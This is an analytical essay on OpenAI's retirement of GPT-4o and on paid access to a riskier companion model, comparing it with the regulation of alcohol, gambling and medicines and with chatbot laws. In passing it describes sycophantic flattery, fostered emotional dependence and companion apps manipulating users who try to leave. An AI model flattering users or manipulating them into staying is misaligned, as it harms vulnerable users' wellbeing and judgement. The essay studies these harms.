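Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model* (2026) says many fans thought the version still available to developers was a poor substitute for the one they had lost. Anyone who rebuilt a companion with that version will lose it again in January 2027. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave only half the minimum notice its policy promises for generally available models.

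Other companies tried to attract the displaced users. Nastia's *Best ChatGPT 4o Alternative* advertises "uncensored" chat and claims to explain where 800,000 GPT-4o users are going. That number is the company's figure for GPT-4o's daily users, not a count of people who moved. The advertisement shows that users could easily reach an alternative with fewer restrictions, but it isn't evidence that they chose Nastia.

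Users could also turn to open models, whose weights anyone can download, but GPT-4o was never one of them. By October 2026, a petition for OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights had 472 signatures, while an older one to keep the model available in ChatGPT and to developers had 23,930. The older petition had more time and publicity, but the gap suggests that most supporters wanted the service back and had little interest in running a model themselves.

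A case in China gives clearer evidence on whether users move to other systems. On 15 July 2026, new rules on humanlike AI came into force, and at least two large platforms removed the companions that users had built. 姜 (2026), in *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天*, spoke to more than ten people about their AI lovers. Some users had exported over a million characters of chat and loaded them into programs on their own computers. Others thought a transplanted companion would no longer be the same one and said goodbye. One of them, Cheng Yu, was still so distracted a month later that she cut her hand without noticing.

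People in the GPT-4o campaign rarely discussed switching to another service. Alternatives were the main theme of only 2.3% of the posts Wu could classify, and Lai found few stories of people taking their companion elsewhere. Lai thinks this is because users saw the companion as inseparable from GPT-4o. But when another app, Soulmate, closed, many of the 58 users Banks surveyed tried to recreate their companions on a different platform (*Disrupted Companionship*).

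Nobody has published counts of where GPT-4o users went. People who accepted the new default without complaint would hardly show up in this evidence, and they may well be the majority, since staying required no effort.

### Did they fare worse?

There is no good evidence on whether GPT-4o's users fared better or worse after its retirement in February 2026. Lai's posts and the main survey date from before the retirement. A follow-up by Duchesne and Xu had 110 answers, all from the week before it. Wu's posts run to the end of March 2026, but they record what people demanded, and Wu says they can't capture longer-term migration or adaptation. *Disrupted Companionship* compares people's psychological and social responses to disruptions across several platforms, which is closer to what is needed. But nobody seems to have tracked a group of GPT-4o's users from before the retirement to months afterwards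 and compared their health with that of similar people who hadn't lost access to a model.

The grief was real, and it counts as a harm even if it passes. Without better evidence, a simple calculation at least shows what the answer depends on. Let r be the number of serious injuries a year per 1,000 people who use the riskier model, d the number with the default model, and s the number with a less safe substitute. If the company withdraws the model, a share m of users moves to the substitute and the rest accept the default. The loss itself causes t injuries per 1,000 people in the first year. In that year, keeping the model is safer if:

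r < (1 − m) × d + m × s + t

Suppose r is 10, d is 6 and s is 18 (these numbers are invented). If losing the model injures nobody, keeping it is safer only if more than a third of users would move to the substitute. If losing it causes two injuries per 1,000, keeping it is safer if more than a sixth would move. If s is instead 10, so the substitute is no more dangerous than the old model, and losing the model injures nobody, withdrawal is safer as long as anyone accepts the default.

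The main difference from OxyContin is what people could switch to. People who could no longer crush their tablets found heroin nearby, which was worse. People who lost GPT-4o found a newer OpenAI model in the same window, which was probably safer for someone in crisis, as tests by Keeman and Keeman suggest. The worrying alternatives are companion apps. De Freitas and colleagues found that some, but not all, manipulate users who try to leave, so the risk depends a lot on which app a person picks. An app that runs GPT-4o through developer access also lacks ChatGPT's safety router, so a user could end up with much the same model and less protection.

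The calculation covers only injuries and leaves out what people got from GPT-4o, such as help with work, company in the evenings or, for some, a way to organise their thoughts. If the default model can't replace these things, withdrawing GPT-4o may leave users worse off even if it injures nobody.

### Is a $20 subscription harm reduction?

The paid tier that OpenAI ran from August 2025 to February 2026 had one feature of harm reduction. It kept people who were determined to use GPT-4o inside ChatGPT, where the safety router was running from autumn 2025. That was probably safer than having the same conversations in an unsupervised app.

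OpenAI's tier otherwise had little in common with a heroin clinic. Clinics admit people who are already addicted and haven't been helped by other treatments, while OpenAI admitted anyone who paid. The people who run a clinic judge it by overdoses, health and crime. OpenAI planned to judge its tier by usage, which doesn't show whether a user is thriving or unable to stop.

The router was also the only help specific to the tier, and many of the people it was meant to help hated it. In the survey, 47% of current users said worries about routing had kept them from getting support they needed at a critical moment. Among the follow-up's respondents, who all had a disability or condition and used GPT-4o as an aid, only 3% said the router and other guardrails had led them to reach out to other people. These answers come from campaigners, but a safeguard that scares people away from talking about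 their worst moments isn't working well, even if it identifies the danger correctly.

Users might not have welcomed more help. When Duchesne and Xu asked the same group what they would accept instead of the router, 94% chose signing a waiver, 62% unobtrusive safety pop-ups and 56% an educational course, but only 18% would accept having a human step in. The tier's most committed customers wanted the model far more than they wanted support. To meet the third condition, a provider would therefore have to offer help that people use, and just adding a helpline number wouldn't be enough.

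Harm reduction doesn't always require support. A shop that sells e-cigarettes to smokers provides no counselling, but the sale can still reduce harm because a smoker who switches completely inhales far fewer toxins. GPT-4o, by contrast, was riskier than the model OpenAI wanted people to use. A commercial tier that offers the more dangerous model without effective support is ordinary retail rather than harm reduction, even if it protects a few customers from something worse.

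The case for a temporary tier is better. It could give people like Ruth time to adjust, as a doctor reduces a dose over months. But OpenAI restored GPT-4o without setting an end date. Naito argues that attachment makes later safety changes harder, because users come to see them as the removal of someone close. If that is right, keeping the model available with no end date gives people longer to grow attached and little reason to prepare for losing it. A phased retirement with a known date would be easier to defend as harm reduction for existing users, though this would not justify admitting new ones.

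## How are addictive products sold to adults regulated, and does the comparison hold?

Governments let adults buy alcohol and cigarettes and place bets, but they control who may sell these things, what they cost and how companies promote them. None of these systems lets someone buy just because they can pay, and where governments raise prices, they do it to make people buy less. A paid tier for a riskier chatbot is quite different, because payment grants access. It is harder to say whether governments should regulate chatbots like alcohol or gambling, because researchers disagree about whether chatbots are addictive and some users clearly benefit from them. The companion-chatbot laws in force in New York and California protect adults in a suicidal crisis and don't let them opt out of that protection. From January 2027, though, adults in New York will be able to get a flattering chatbot by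 proving their age.

### The main tools

A shop in Scotland needs a licence to sell alcohol. Staff commit an offence if they sell to a child or someone drunk, and the local licensing board can suspend the licence. Losing it would cost the shop far more than it earns from one sale, so staff have a good reason to refuse these customers.

Governments can raise the price of a product with a tax or a minimum price. A tax brings in money for the state, while a minimum price leaves the extra money with the sellers. Scotland's minimum price for alcohol is 65p per unit (10 ml of pure alcohol), so shops can't sell a standard bottle of vodka, which contains about 26 units, for less than about £17. Governments can also limit advertising to reduce demand. Britain bans almost all tobacco advertising and makes shops keep cigarettes out of sight, which protects people who are trying to quit as well as those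 who have never smoked.

Some rules are specific to gambling. Britain limits bets on online slot machines to £5 a spin, or £2 for customers aged 18 to 24, which slows losses without stopping anyone from playing. British gambling companies must also check for signs of financial trouble, such as bankruptcy, once a customer's net deposits pass £150 in 30 days. Self-exclusion lets gamblers ban themselves. Sweden has had a national self-exclusion register since 2019, and licensed companies must turn away anyone on it until the chosen period ends. Self-exclusion resembles the instruction that Ruth, the lonely bookkeeper, might write while she is well.

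The strictest controls apply to a few hazardous medicines. Isotretinoin treats severe acne but can cause serious birth defects. In the United States, everyone who prescribes, distributes, dispenses or takes it must register with the iPLEDGE programme. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* describes the original procedure for women. The patient signed a consent form and named two forms of contraception, and her doctor recorded two negative pregnancy test results. Every month she took another test, received more counselling and named her contraceptives again. Her answer had to match her doctor's.

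### Scotland's minimum price for alcohol

Scotland introduced a minimum price for alcohol of 50p per unit on 1 May 2018. *Evaluation of Minimum Unit Pricing of Alcohol* cites an estimate that this would affect 47% of the alcohol sold in shops. The policy mostly raised the price of cheap, strong drink and did not affect the price of expensive wine.

*Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations* (Wyper, Mackay and colleagues, 2023) compared Scotland with England, which had no minimum price. The study used records from January 2012 to December 2020 to estimate how far Scotland departed from its earlier trend once the policy began. Deaths caused entirely by alcohol were an estimated 13.4% lower than they would have been without the policy. Hospital admissions were an estimated 4.1% lower, though that difference could be due to chance.

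Earlier studies had found that alcohol sales fell by only 3%, but deaths could fall by much more because the heaviest drinkers buy a lot of the cheapest alcohol. The comparison with England helps separate the policy's effects from those of the pandemic, which affected both countries in 2020, though it can't rule out the effects of every other difference between them. This is strong evidence for a policy that couldn't be tested in a randomized trial.

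However, Public Health Scotland's evaluation found no clear evidence that people who were already dependent on alcohol drank less under the policy, and some of them cut back on food or heating to pay for alcohol. A minimum price can therefore reduce harm across a population while making life harder for some of the people at greatest risk. It also has to keep up with inflation to stay effective, as Holmes, Morris and colleagues (2026) note in *Public health impacts of increasing the minimum unit price for alcohol*. Scotland raised its minimum price to 65p per unit in September 2024.

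### Gamblers who ban themselves

The evidence on self-exclusion seems contradictory. *Self-exclusion from gambling* cites a survey of people who had signed a lifetime ban, on average about six years earlier, and only 13% of them had not gambled since. In a German study, 28.1% of gamblers could play gambling machines despite their ban. But *Qualitative Experience of Self-Exclusion Programs* cites research in which 85% of self-excluders stopped gambling or gambled less.

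These figures can all be right, because someone who used to bet every day and now bets twice a year has broken the ban but is much better off. None of them measures what the same people would have done without a ban. Gamblers who exclude themselves have already decided to change, and some would have cut down anyway. *Prevention and Harm Reduction Interventions for Adult Gambling at the Local Level* found that existing reviews disagree about whether self-exclusion reduces gambling but agree that people who use it generally benefit, for example by feeling less depressed or getting on better with their families.

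A national self-exclusion register works better than a ban at one casino, but it can't cover foreign websites. Håkansson and Komzia (2023) surveyed 1,505 recent gamblers in Sweden for *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* and found that 9% had used self-exclusion, so it can reach a sizeable group. People interviewed for *Exploring the Users’ Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder* reported major advantages to the service, but they wanted countries to cooperate against overseas sites and wanted the register to link them to treatment.

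Self-exclusion might work better for a model like GPT-4o than it does for gambling. Slot machines are much alike, so an excluded gambler can easily find another. Many of GPT-4o's most attached users felt that their companion existed only in that model, and few of them talked about moving elsewhere. If Ruth barred herself from the old model for six months, she might not be very tempted to use a companion app instead. A provider could offer self-exclusion at almost no cost, though it would help only people who want to stop.

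### Isotretinoin and the limits of procedure

iPLEDGE's strict procedures were not enough to prevent pregnancies among women taking isotretinoin. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* reports more than 4,600 such pregnancies between 2006 and 2017. The annual rate peaked at 0.65% in iPLEDGE's first year and then settled between 0.3% and 0.5%. Comparisons with the less demanding American programme before it found no significant reduction in the number of exposed pregnancies.

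Canada's voluntary programme also asks for written consent, two negative pregnancy tests and two reliable forms of contraception. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* describes a study of 59,271 Canadian patients that found between 3.1 and 6.2 pregnancies per 1,000 users during treatment. That is close to the American rate, although the two countries counted differently. At most a third of the Canadian patients were taking oral contraceptives. Some were surely using other methods, but the study found more broadly that people often don't follow the programme's rules.

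These results suggest that extra forms and monthly confirmations may add little once people have had a clear warning, which is another reason not to ask Ruth to renew her consent too often. The rules as a whole may still prevent some pregnancies, since nobody knows how many there would be without a programme.

Clozapine is a closer comparison for Ruth, because its monitoring protects the person who takes it. The drug treats schizophrenia but can dangerously lower the number of white blood cells. For decades, American pharmacies could not dispense it without recent blood test results. A blood test can reveal danger even when the patient feels fine, which no consent form can do. A chatbot company's nearest equivalent is checking the user's conversations, which is far less accurate. The American regulator dropped the compulsory clozapine programme in 2025, partly because it made the drug harder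 to get. Regulators also have to consider that a safeguard can keep people from something that helps them.

### Prices that deter and prices that admit

Under each of these systems, a buyer must meet some condition besides paying. Someone buying alcohol must be an adult and sober, a gambler must not be on the exclusion register, and an isotretinoin patient needs a doctor who thinks the benefits are worth the danger. Cigarette buyers need only be adults, but sellers face taxes, advertising bans and inspections. OpenAI faced no comparable rules when it offered GPT-4o through a paid tier.

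*Connecting Methods to Policy* describes a minimum alcohol price as a financial deterrent against buying cheap, strong drinks. The $20 monthly fee for ChatGPT Plus was the price of a general subscription that included GPT-4o, and it was not set to discourage people from using a riskier model.

A flat fee discourages some people from signing up, but it can't discourage subscribers from using the model more. At $20 a month, someone who uses it for 25 hours a month pays 80 cents an hour, while someone who uses it for six hours a day pays about 11 cents. Neither pays anything for an extra hour. Under a minimum alcohol price, by contrast, every extra drink costs at least the legal minimum.

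OpenAI's price kept the riskier model away from hundreds of millions of free users, which probably reduced the total number of people exposed. But any arbitrary barrier would do that, such as offering the model only one day a week. A barrier should be judged by whether it keeps out the people most likely to be hurt, and a fee may do the opposite if those people are the most eager to pay.

### Is anyone addicted to a chatbot?

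The comparison with alcohol and gambling is strongest if people can't stop using chatbots when they want to. Psychiatry officially recognises very few addictions that don't involve a drug, and neither the American diagnostic manual nor the World Health Organization's classification has a diagnosis for chatbots. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* notes that the American manual includes gambling disorder but lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition that needs more study, while the WHO's classification includes both gambling and gaming.

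Some researchers think the existing framework fits. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (2026), Tamás Treuer and Adrienne Incze argue that a chatbot's apparent attention and empathy can turn a tool into a relationship, and that intensive use may destabilise vulnerable people. They think this can count as a behavioural addiction, even though no drug is involved. Their article is a viewpoint based on early clinical observations and doesn't measure how common the problem is.

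Other researchers have tried to measure addiction to AI. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* describes several new questionnaires and a study of young adults in Bogotá who, under some conditions, found AI tools more rewarding than money. It also cites a study of Danish high school students in which those who talked to chatbots as friends were lonelier than those who didn't use chatbots. Neither result is good evidence of addiction. People prefer many useful things to money without being addicted to them, and the Danish students may have turned to chatbots because they were already lonely.

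The psychologist Joël Billieux and two colleagues, however, have argued that "ChatGPT addiction" is a label without an established disorder behind it. Researchers often make a questionnaire by taking the signs of drug addiction and replacing the drug with a chatbot, so ordinary reliance can produce a high score. An accountant might think about spreadsheets all day, use them more every year and feel anxious when they stop working, but nobody would call that an addiction. *The role of artificial intelligence in general, and large language models specifically*, a short paper by researchers who study addictive behaviour, also questions the term.

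People disagree about the comparison partly because they have different users in mind. The scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* found that many studies treat problematic AI use as addiction or habit and look for salience (the chatbot dominates a person's thoughts), tolerance (they need more of it) and withdrawal (they feel bad without it). But a student who has a chatbot write every essay may show none of these signs and still be losing a skill. Another user may be deeply attached to a model and able to stop at any time. A better test is whether people keep failing to cut down while their sleep, work or friendships suffer. Some users describe this, but nobody has good figures on how many.

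The sceptics are right that the evidence doesn't yet support a diagnosis, but that doesn't settle what governments should do. Governments regulated gambling long before psychiatrists classed it as an addiction in 2013, and a product can exploit weak self-control without causing a recognised disorder. The lack of good figures is a better argument against severe measures, such as a ban, than against mild ones, such as self-exclusion.

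### Where chatbots differ

Brewers and betting companies earn a large share of their money from heavy users, which gives them a reason to encourage the most harmful behaviour. The parallel is only partial for a chatbot with a flat subscription, because heavy use brings in no extra money. An app that charges for extra messages or virtual gifts is much closer to a casino, because it earns more when people use it heavily.

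Chatbots also have benefits that cigarettes lack, and in this respect they are more like medicines. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* cites a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults using a companion chatbot credited it with temporarily halting suicidal thoughts. These are users' own judgments, and some might have recovered anyway, but even a small real effect would matter a great deal. The case for keeping GPT-4o in a riskier tier, however, depends on the benefits it offers beyond the default model. If the default would have helped the same people, their recovery supports offering chatbots in general but not keeping GPT-4o.

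A more serious difference, at least in the United States, is that a ban on AI flattery restricts speech, which a tax on whisky doesn't. When New York was considering such a ban for children, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, objected that it would effectively eliminate personalised AI tutoring and creative writing, and would restrict teenagers' access to information. CCIA (2026) also warned that teenagers might turn to unregulated foreign AI companions. The group has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its concern that the ban would be too broad is reasonable, because good tutors praise students and remember what they find hard.

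American courts have not settled how far the Constitution protects a chatbot's output. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, and in 2025 it upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages. A law restricting what chatbots may say to adults would probably be harder to defend than either. The First Amendment does not prevent OpenAI from choosing to withdraw a model, because it restricts only the government.

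Finally, a company can change a chatbot after selling it. OpenAI can change the model Ruth uses overnight, whereas a distiller can't weaken the whisky already in her cupboard. A regulator could therefore ask the company to fix how the model handles crises without making it less warm, which is more precise than making a dangerous model expensive. But the company can also make the product worse without the customer's agreement, as happened with GPT-4o in April 2025. Drug regulators approve a fixed formula, so a comparable rule for chatbots would have to cover every significant update.

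### The laws that already apply

The table lists the existing chatbot rules that matter most for an adult who wants a riskier model, as of December 2026.

| Law | Status | What it does for adults | Can an adult opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Crisis protocol; notice if the chatbot could pass for a person | No |
| California, Adam's Law | Most duties start in July 2027 | Children's protections, unless the company determines users' ages | Yes, if the company determines that they are adults |
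| New York, Article 47 | In force since November 2025 | Crisis protocol; regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human | No |
| New York, Article 48 | Starts in January 2027 | Ban on 12 features until an age check | Yes, by proving their age |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force since February 2025 | Ban on seriously harmful manipulation and exploitation | No |

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. That probably includes ChatGPT, since the exemptions are for narrower products such as customer-service bots. A company may offer such a chatbot only if it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

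The July 2025 version of the bill would have done more for adults by requiring companies to take reasonable steps against emotionally manipulative tactics that maximise engagement, according to the California Legislature's analysis, *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025). Lawmakers dropped that duty before passing the bill, so the final law addresses suicide but gives adults no specific protection against sycophancy, dependence or delusion.

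New York's Article 47 has a similar gap. Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), companies must detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. They must also remind users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours after that. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, the reminders apply regardless of age and penalties can reach $15,000 a day.

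Neither state lets adults opt out of the crisis protocol, even if they pay or consent. A company could probably let adults on a riskier tier turn off its safety router, as some GPT-4o users wanted, but only if it kept another protocol that satisfied the law.

### Protections that adults can leave

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a much broader law on 28 October 2026, as Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The law is meant for children, but it also affects adults because the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars companies from providing any of 12 features unless they have used an approved method to establish that the user isn't a minor. These features include flattery or sycophancy, claims to have human emotions, and suggestions of a personal relationship with the user. A user's own statement that they are an adult is not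 enough.

From 1 January, Ruth would have to prove her age to use her sycophantic model in New York. Once she had, Article 48 would no longer protect her from flattery, although the crisis protocol would still apply. Any contract waiving a company's liability for breaking Article 48 is void, so a company can't replace the age check with a signed form.

California has made a similar choice in Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies either to determine users' ages or to give everyone the main protections for children. These protections include default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day, the closest thing in chatbot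 law to a gambling stake limit. They also include reasonable measures against encouraging emotional reliance and against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". This wording is more workable than New York's, which makes no exception for deserved praise.

Adam's Law also requires a company to assess the risks to children before it releases a substantially modified chatbot. No equivalent exists for adults. If one had existed in April 2025, OpenAI would have had to look for harms before releasing the update that made its chatbot flatter users, though it might still have looked for the wrong harms.

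Both states have in effect approved an adults-only tier. They treat flattery as too dangerous for a 17-year-old but acceptable for anyone 18 or older, which is roughly how most countries treat alcohol. But they have adopted the age limit without the taxes, seller licences or limits on use that apply to alcohol or gambling.

### Europe's ban on exploitation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act applies whether the user is an adult or a child. It bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only where the system distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

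The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* say that the ban on manipulation can apply even if nobody at the company meant to manipulate users, for instance if a model picked up manipulative techniques in training. It can also apply when people are aware of an attempt to influence them but can't resist it, so a warning on a consent screen would not be enough to make such a system legal. The Act's preamble mentions consent in connection with lawful medical treatment, but the Act has no general exception for adults who consent to manipulation.

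This probably doesn't outlaw a model like GPT-4o. The Commission says regulators should read the bans narrowly, and they would need to show a plausible link between a technique, a changed decision and significant harm. Sycophancy that makes Ruth feel good about her poems wouldn't meet that test, but a companion that pleads with a suicidal user not to seek help might. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment and that the Commission's guidelines aren't binding.

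The ban on exploiting vulnerability has another gap, because serious mental illness can count as a disability but ordinary loneliness and grief probably don't. The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would use a wider test in consumer law. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would cover any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment. A recent bereavement could meet that test. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) adds that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, so the rules could apply to a chatbot that manipulates users into staying.

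The proposal would also let users switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling, as reported in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). In New York, by contrast, the protection is on until an adult removes it. A switch would help people who know they want to cut down more than people who haven't noticed a problem. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to agree to any part of the proposal.

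## Do paywalls select for the most vulnerable users?

A paywall probably leaves a riskier tier with an unusually high share of vulnerable users, because people who depend on a model will pay more to keep it. But nobody seems to have published a comparison of paying and free users that would confirm this. Even if the share is high, a fee may still expose fewer vulnerable people to the riskier model than free access would.

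Risk selection happens when a price or rule leaves a group with a higher or lower share of vulnerable people than the general population. A vulnerable user here is someone more likely than most to be harmed by the model, such as a person with a history of mania or one who has tried to use it less and failed.

### Why dependent users stay when a price appears

Suppose Ruth, the lonely bookkeeper, would pay up to $60 a month for her sycophantic model. Her nephew likes the same model's jokes and would pay up to $3. Both use the model while it is free. At $20 a month, he switches to the default and she stays. Ruth is no lonelier than before, but the average user of the old model is now more like her. Insurers call a version of this problem adverse selection. When premiums go up, healthy customers tend to leave first, and those who remain are sicker on average.

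The effect may have been stronger for GPT-4o because people could grow attached to it before they had to pay. It was ChatGPT's default for more than a year, available for free, before OpenAI put it behind a subscription. Users then had to pay or lose it. Someone who is asked to pay from the first day has much less to lose by declining.

Some users describe paying for this reason. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that seemed to come from teenagers or to concern them. One attached user kept renewing a paid plan because losing access "felt unbearable". Another was thinking of spending "money I did not really have" to see how a new companion would develop without restrictions. The paper doesn't report how many users paid or why, so these quotations are evidence that this happens, but not that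 it is common. Some dependent drinkers made similar sacrifices under Scotland's minimum price for alcohol.

### Why a price may keep vulnerable people out

A fee also excludes people who badly want the model but can't afford it. Loneliness and mental illness are common among people with little money, so a fee could exclude a larger share of vulnerable users than of other users. Clark, writing for the University of California, reports that research from its San Diego business school found that legalising online gambling increased irresponsible gambling more among lower-income consumers than higher-income ones. If the people a chatbot can most easily hurt also tend to be poor, a $20 fee will keep some of them away. This protection is crude, since the poorer gamblers evidently found money to bet, and the fee also excludes poor people the model would have helped.

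A fee may well reduce the number of minors in a tier, since many teenagers have no bank card or have a parent who reads the statement. But it won't reliably keep them out, because plenty of teenagers do pay for things online. Meschik, Hammer and colleagues surveyed 2,308 Austrian pupils aged 10 to 19 for *Heavy spenders in digital games* (2026). Of the 1,952 who had played games with in-game purchases, 818 (42%) had spent money on them in the past year.

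A price can also deter impulsive use, but only until the user subscribes. Someone who is miserable at two in the morning might open a free chatbot but not stop to enter card details for a paid one.

Price rises reduce demand even for addictive products. *The price of a drink* cites two reviews of research from several countries, which put the median price elasticity of alcohol at about −0.5, meaning that a 10% price rise might reduce demand by about 5%. But this average doesn't show which customers cut back, so it doesn't show what mix of people remains. It is also a poor guide to what happens when something free starts to cost $20 a month, because elasticity describes percentage changes, and a rise from zero can't be expressed as a percentage.

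### High spenders are not always vulnerable

Researchers have measured how much other industries earn from their heaviest customers. *How dependent is the alcohol industry on heavy drinking in England?* (Bhattacharya, Angus and colleagues, 2018) estimated that the industry would lose 38% of its revenue, about £13 billion a year, if everyone kept to the government's guideline of 14 units a week. The estimate drew on a health survey of 16,872 people and spending diaries from 9,975 households.

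Online gambling companies also depend heavily on a small number of customers. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (Forrest and McHale, 2024) confirmed this using a year of transactions by about 140,000 people in Britain, although the size of the group varied by gambling product. The review *Gambling consumption and harm* describes an earlier study by Grönroos and colleagues that counted problem gamblers and top spenders separately. The table compares that study's results with those for alcohol and games.

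| Market | Group | Share of people | Share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol, England | Drink above the guideline | 25% | 68% | Bhattacharya and colleagues |
| Alcohol, England | Drink at harmful levels | 4% | 23% | Bhattacharya and colleagues |
| Gambling | Problem gamblers | 2.8% | 18.8% | *Gambling consumption and harm* |
| Gambling | Highest spenders | 4.2% | 50% | *Gambling consumption and harm* |
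| In-game purchases, Austrian pupils | Highest spenders | 10% | 61.4% | Meschik and colleagues |

Some people spend a lot because they are rich or keen, and people in trouble may have little to spend. Harmful drinkers in England consumed 30% of the alcohol but provided only 23% of the revenue, because heavy drinkers tend to buy cheaper drinks. In the study by Grönroos and colleagues, 46% of problem gamblers were among the highest spenders, but only 29% of the highest spenders were problem gamblers, so a company that contacted all its top spenders would mostly reach people without a gambling problem. Problem gambling was still far more common among the highest spenders than among the other gamblers, fewer than 2% of whom had a problem.

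Among the Austrian pupils, heavy spenders showed signs of gaming or gambling disorder more often than casual spenders did, but spending was not significantly linked to how well off their families were. This is evidence against the idea that big spenders are just people with money to spare. The numbers are modest, though, as only 818 pupils had paid for anything and 103 had gambled.

None of these markets works quite like a flat subscription, under which heavy and light users pay the same. Spending is also more closely tied to harm in gambling, because losing more money than one can afford is part of what makes someone a problem gambler. With a chatbot, most of the harm comes from the conversations rather than the fee.

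A closer comparison is between people who pay something and people who pay nothing. Research on loot boxes provides one. A loot box is a bundle of items that a player can buy in a video game without knowing what is inside. *Loot box spending is associated with problem gambling but not mental wellbeing* reports these average scores for players of games with loot boxes:

| Measure | Spent nothing | Spent something |
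|---|---|---|
| Problem gambling | 1.07 | 2.20 |
| Disordered gaming | 15.65 | 16.90 |
| Psychological distress | 23.91 | 24.20 |
| Mental wellbeing | 45.81 | 46.09 |

Payers had about twice the problem gambling score of non-payers, a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, but the two groups had almost the same levels of distress and wellbeing. So the price seems to have selected for the particular weakness that loot boxes appeal to, not for unhappiness in general. If chatbots are similar, a paid tier built around a sycophantic model might attract people prone to emotional reliance without attracting unusually many who are depressed or psychotic.

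Whether a paywall selects for vulnerable users also depends on what people are paying for. In *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, Zendle and Cairns (2018) surveyed 7,422 gamers and found that the severity of problem gambling explained 5.4% of the variation in loot box spending but only 0.4% of the variation in spending on other items in games. They couldn't tell whether loot boxes lead people into problem gambling or attract people who already have a problem. Many people buy ChatGPT Plus for programming or office work, so the subscription alone may likewise select only weakly for vulnerability. Picking GPT-4o from a sub-menu after subscribing may select much more strongly.

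### Seventeen per cent of a smaller group

A paywall can raise the share of users who are vulnerable while reducing their number. In an invented example, a riskier model has 1,000,000 users, of whom 20,000 (2%) are vulnerable. When the company starts charging for it, half of the vulnerable users (10,000) and 5% of the other 980,000 (49,000) subscribe. The tier now has 59,000 users, about 17% of whom are vulnerable.

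That rate is more than eight times as high as before, but the model now reaches 10,000 vulnerable people, down from 20,000 when it was free. The company can correctly say that it has halved the number at risk, even though critics are also right that one subscriber in six is vulnerable.

In general, if v is the vulnerable share of all users, s is the share of vulnerable users who subscribe and q is the share of other users who subscribe, then:

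vulnerable share of the tier = (v × s) / (v × s + (1 − v) × q)

The number of vulnerable people in the tier depends on v and s but not on q. Their share depends on all three, and it exceeds the original rate whenever s is greater than q. Changing the assumptions gives very different tiers, again starting from 1,000,000 users:

| What changes | Vulnerable users who subscribe | Others who subscribe | Vulnerable people in the tier | Everyone in the tier | Vulnerable share |
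|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 5% | 10,000 | 59,000 | 17% |
| Dependence matters less | 10% | 5% | 2,000 | 51,000 | 4% |
| Poverty keeps vulnerable users out | 2% | 5% | 400 | 49,400 | 0.8% |
| Nearly all vulnerable users pay | 90% | 5% | 18,000 | 67,000 | 27% |
| The fee is higher | 40% | 1% | 8,000 | 17,800 | 45% |
| Only 0.15% of users are vulnerable | 50% | 5% | 750 | 50,675 | 1.5% |

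The higher fee produces the highest share of vulnerable subscribers, 45%, but exposes 2,000 fewer vulnerable people than the original fee. A tier's vulnerable share is therefore a bad measure of how much harm it does. The last row uses OpenAI's estimate of how many users show heightened attachment in a given week. The fee still concentrates vulnerable users about tenfold there, but more than 98% of subscribers aren't vulnerable.

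The drop in the number of vulnerable users probably overstates the fee's benefit, because those who pay are likely to be the most dependent. Suppose the fee drives away half of the vulnerable users, but the half who stay were already having 80% of the dangerous conversations when the model was free. The fee then prevents only 20% of those conversations. If the subscribers go on to have 25% more dangerous conversations than before, perhaps because a paid plan lets them use the model more, the total returns to its original level.

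The effect of a paid tier also depends on what the company would otherwise have done. The tier in the first row protects 10,000 vulnerable people compared with free access, but it exposes another 10,000 compared with withdrawing the model. Some of those exposed might otherwise have gone to a worse app. Both comparisons apply to GPT-4o, because OpenAI withdrew the free model before restoring it as a paid one. That decision looks more cautious than the original free access but less cautious than the withdrawal.

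The tier would also give the company a financial reason to keep vulnerable users subscribed. At $20 each, the 10,000 vulnerable subscribers would bring in $200,000 of the tier's $1.18 million a month, so a company that helped all of them to leave would lose about a sixth of the tier's revenue. This incentive is weaker than the alcohol industry's.

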